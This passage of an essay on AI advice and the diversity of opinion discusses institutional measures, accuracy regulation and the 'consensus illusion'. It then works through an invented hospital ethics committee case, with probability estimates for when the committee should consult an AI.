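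Publishing the rules still has value because critics can compare them with the models' answers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people will understand AI and help shape it, and Constantin reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Someone who has lived under an unusual practice could use that invitation to object to how the models describe it, though the company would still decide whether to change anything.

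### What institutions and governments can do

A hospital, school or parliament can change how its members use AI without waiting for developers to act. Governments can also pay for alternatives and require companies to provide information.

| Measure | Where its support comes from | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Write down one's own view before asking AI | Experiments and simulations in which people or agents work apart before sharing | People may defend a poor first view because they have committed to it |
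| Set aside periods without AI | Experiments on intermittent contact between people | People may miss useful facts, or not use the break to try anything new |
| Consult several providers | An experiment with small language models trained on different data | It costs more, and similar systems repeat one another's mistakes |
| Fund a public-interest model | Argument | It is expensive, and a government may influence its answers |
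| Audit the variety of answers | Argument, with help from existing measurements | Developers may add variety that is useless to people |

Writing down one's view takes a few minutes and does little harm, even if AI advice turns out not to reduce disagreement. It also gives people a record of whether the AI changed their minds, which Krügel and colleagues found they may otherwise misjudge. A person who knows nothing about a treatment should learn the facts first, because recording a guess isn't useful.

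Periods without AI are harder to arrange. A school can ask students to discuss a moral question for a week before they consult a chatbot, but it can't control what they do at home. In an emergency, a ban could hurt someone who urgently needs information. If a break helps only when people use it to try something new, as in Bernstein and colleagues' experiments, a week in which everyone reads the same textbook would achieve little.

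The value of consulting several providers depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three advisors is wrong 20 percent of the time on a question with a correct answer. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time, and the advisors' agreement may make the user more confident. On a moral question, a second source with different experience probably helps more than a second chatbot.

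A public-interest model is one that a government or charity builds to serve the public instead of earning a profit. It might cover languages and communities that companies neglect. But if its developers train it on much the same text as commercial models, it will probably give much the same answers. A government with limited money might do better to collect material that existing models lack, such as interviews with families who chose an uncommon kind of care. Every provider could then use this material.

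Auditors would have to distinguish useful variety from useless variety. They could describe the same family in different words and check that the recommendation stays the same. They could then change an important fact, such as whether a nurse can visit at night, and check that the advice changes accordingly. A simple diversity score would not capture this distinction and might reward nonsense, as the attempt to train a model to be more diverse showed.

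An auditor has to ask a chatbot the same question many times to find its rare answers. If the chatbot gives one family in twenty a minority recommendation, the auditor has to ask 59 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Auditing hundreds of questions in dozens of languages would require millions of answers, so a regulator would have to choose a few subjects where uniform advice could do the most harm.

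Auditors would also need records that only the companies have. The 2023 review of transient diversity supports requiring businesses to share their research, perhaps after a period of exclusive use so that they still have a reason to do the research. A similar rule could require AI companies to report how often people ask their systems important moral questions and how often the systems recommend each option. They could publish totals without releasing private conversations, although totals can still identify people in very small communities.

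### Rules about accuracy

Regulators have mostly focused on whether AI answers are accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* describes this focus in guidance from data protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden, among others. They have good reasons for it. ChatGPT, for example, falsely told a Norwegian user who asked about himself that he had murdered his children. Preventing errors like this does not reduce any useful variety of opinion.

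An accurate answer can still leave out the main alternatives. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the term "consensus illusion" for an answer that presents a narrow perspective and so gives the false impression that people agree. For example, a chatbot could correctly tell a dying patient's family that most hospitals in the country keep such patients on the ward, and describe that care accurately, but never mention that some hospitals send patients home. The family would not learn that it had a choice.

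The article calls the larger problem the accuracy paradox. As answers become more accurate, people may trust them more and check them less, which would give any remaining narrowness more influence. The article argues that this could happen but does not measure what regulation has done. Better accuracy could also have the opposite effect by correcting a common belief that nobody has chosen a different practice.

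Much of the conflict between accuracy and variety depends on how regulators measure accuracy. A test that compares each answer with one approved answer will penalize a chatbot for mentioning a reasonable alternative. But if doctors or families disagree, an accurate answer has to report that. Regulators could therefore protect variety without accepting falsehoods by checking whether a chatbot describes disputes correctly and expresses uncertainty where the evidence is weak.

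*Beyond Accuracy* recommends keeping accuracy rules and adding safeguards, such as having models express uncertainty, giving users more power and information, and dividing oversight among several bodies. Dividing oversight could help because a single regulator that decided which views count as reasonable would itself be a shared influence on every chatbot. Several regulators could test different rules and compare the results, but companies would face higher costs and sometimes conflicting demands.

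### A hospital ethics committee

An invented hospital has a twelve-member ethics committee. A woman there has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks. She has no relatives, and her doctors disagree about whether to continue treatment. If the committee members considered the case by themselves, seven would favour continuing and three would favour withdrawing treatment. The other two would continue for ten days and then decide based on signs of recovery that everyone had agreed on in advance.

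The hospital's AI recommends continuing treatment. Suppose each member who hears this before forming a view has a 1 in 2 chance of adopting it, independently of the others, and an option comes up only if somebody favours it. There is then a 1 in 4 chance that nobody proposes the ten-day trial and a 1 in 8 chance that nobody proposes withdrawing treatment.

| When the committee consults the AI | Chance that all three options come up | Main drawback |
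|---|---|---|
| Before members form a view | 66% | The AI's verdict may displace an option before anyone explains it |
| After members write down their views | 100% | Members may have based their views on mistaken facts |
| After the committee drafts a recommendation | 100% | New facts or objections come late, when members may resist reopening the case |

Asking first can help. If the AI identifies one of the patient's drugs as a possible reason she is still unconscious, the committee can have her doctors check this before it debates anything else. The harm in the example comes from hearing a verdict, so the committee could start by asking the AI for medical and legal facts without asking what to do. Such facts resemble the separable decisions in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, where uniform advice was most useful.

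If the members write down their views before asking the AI, every option they favour is sure to be listed, but there is no guarantee that anyone will take it seriously. If they heard the AI's verdict and voted immediately, an average of 9.5 of the twelve would still favour continuing, the same as if they had asked before writing. They need to discuss the written views before they hear a verdict or vote. During that discussion, they could ask the AI for an option nobody has listed, or for the conditions under which each option would be best.

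At the end, the committee could ask the AI for the strongest objection to the committee's draft. This doesn't influence the members' first opinions and can expose a gap in their reasoning. But the AI may give every hospital the same objections, and members who have already agreed may treat answering them as a formality. The committee could ask the member least happy with the draft to judge whether it answers the objection.

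The hospital should abandon the whole procedure if the case turns out to be clear. Suppose a clerk finds a valid document in which the woman refused long-term ventilation. Further discussion would only prolong treatment she had refused. The committee has no reason to preserve disagreement about whether to respect her decision, and an AI that found the document early would have helped her.

The effect is larger when many hospitals use the same system. If 200 similar committees asked the AI for a verdict first, about 50 of them would never discuss the ten-day trial. Fewer patients would receive it, and hospitals would learn less about how often it helps. Written views would keep the option under discussion, but later committees would have better evidence only if hospitals recorded what they chose, followed up the results and shared them.

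Hospitals could also test the timing by randomly assigning committees to consult the AI at one of the three points. They could then count the options each committee discussed and, six months later, ask staff and relatives how they judged the decisions. Such a trial would be easier to justify than one that assigned patients to different kinds of care, because every committee could still choose what it thought best for the patient.
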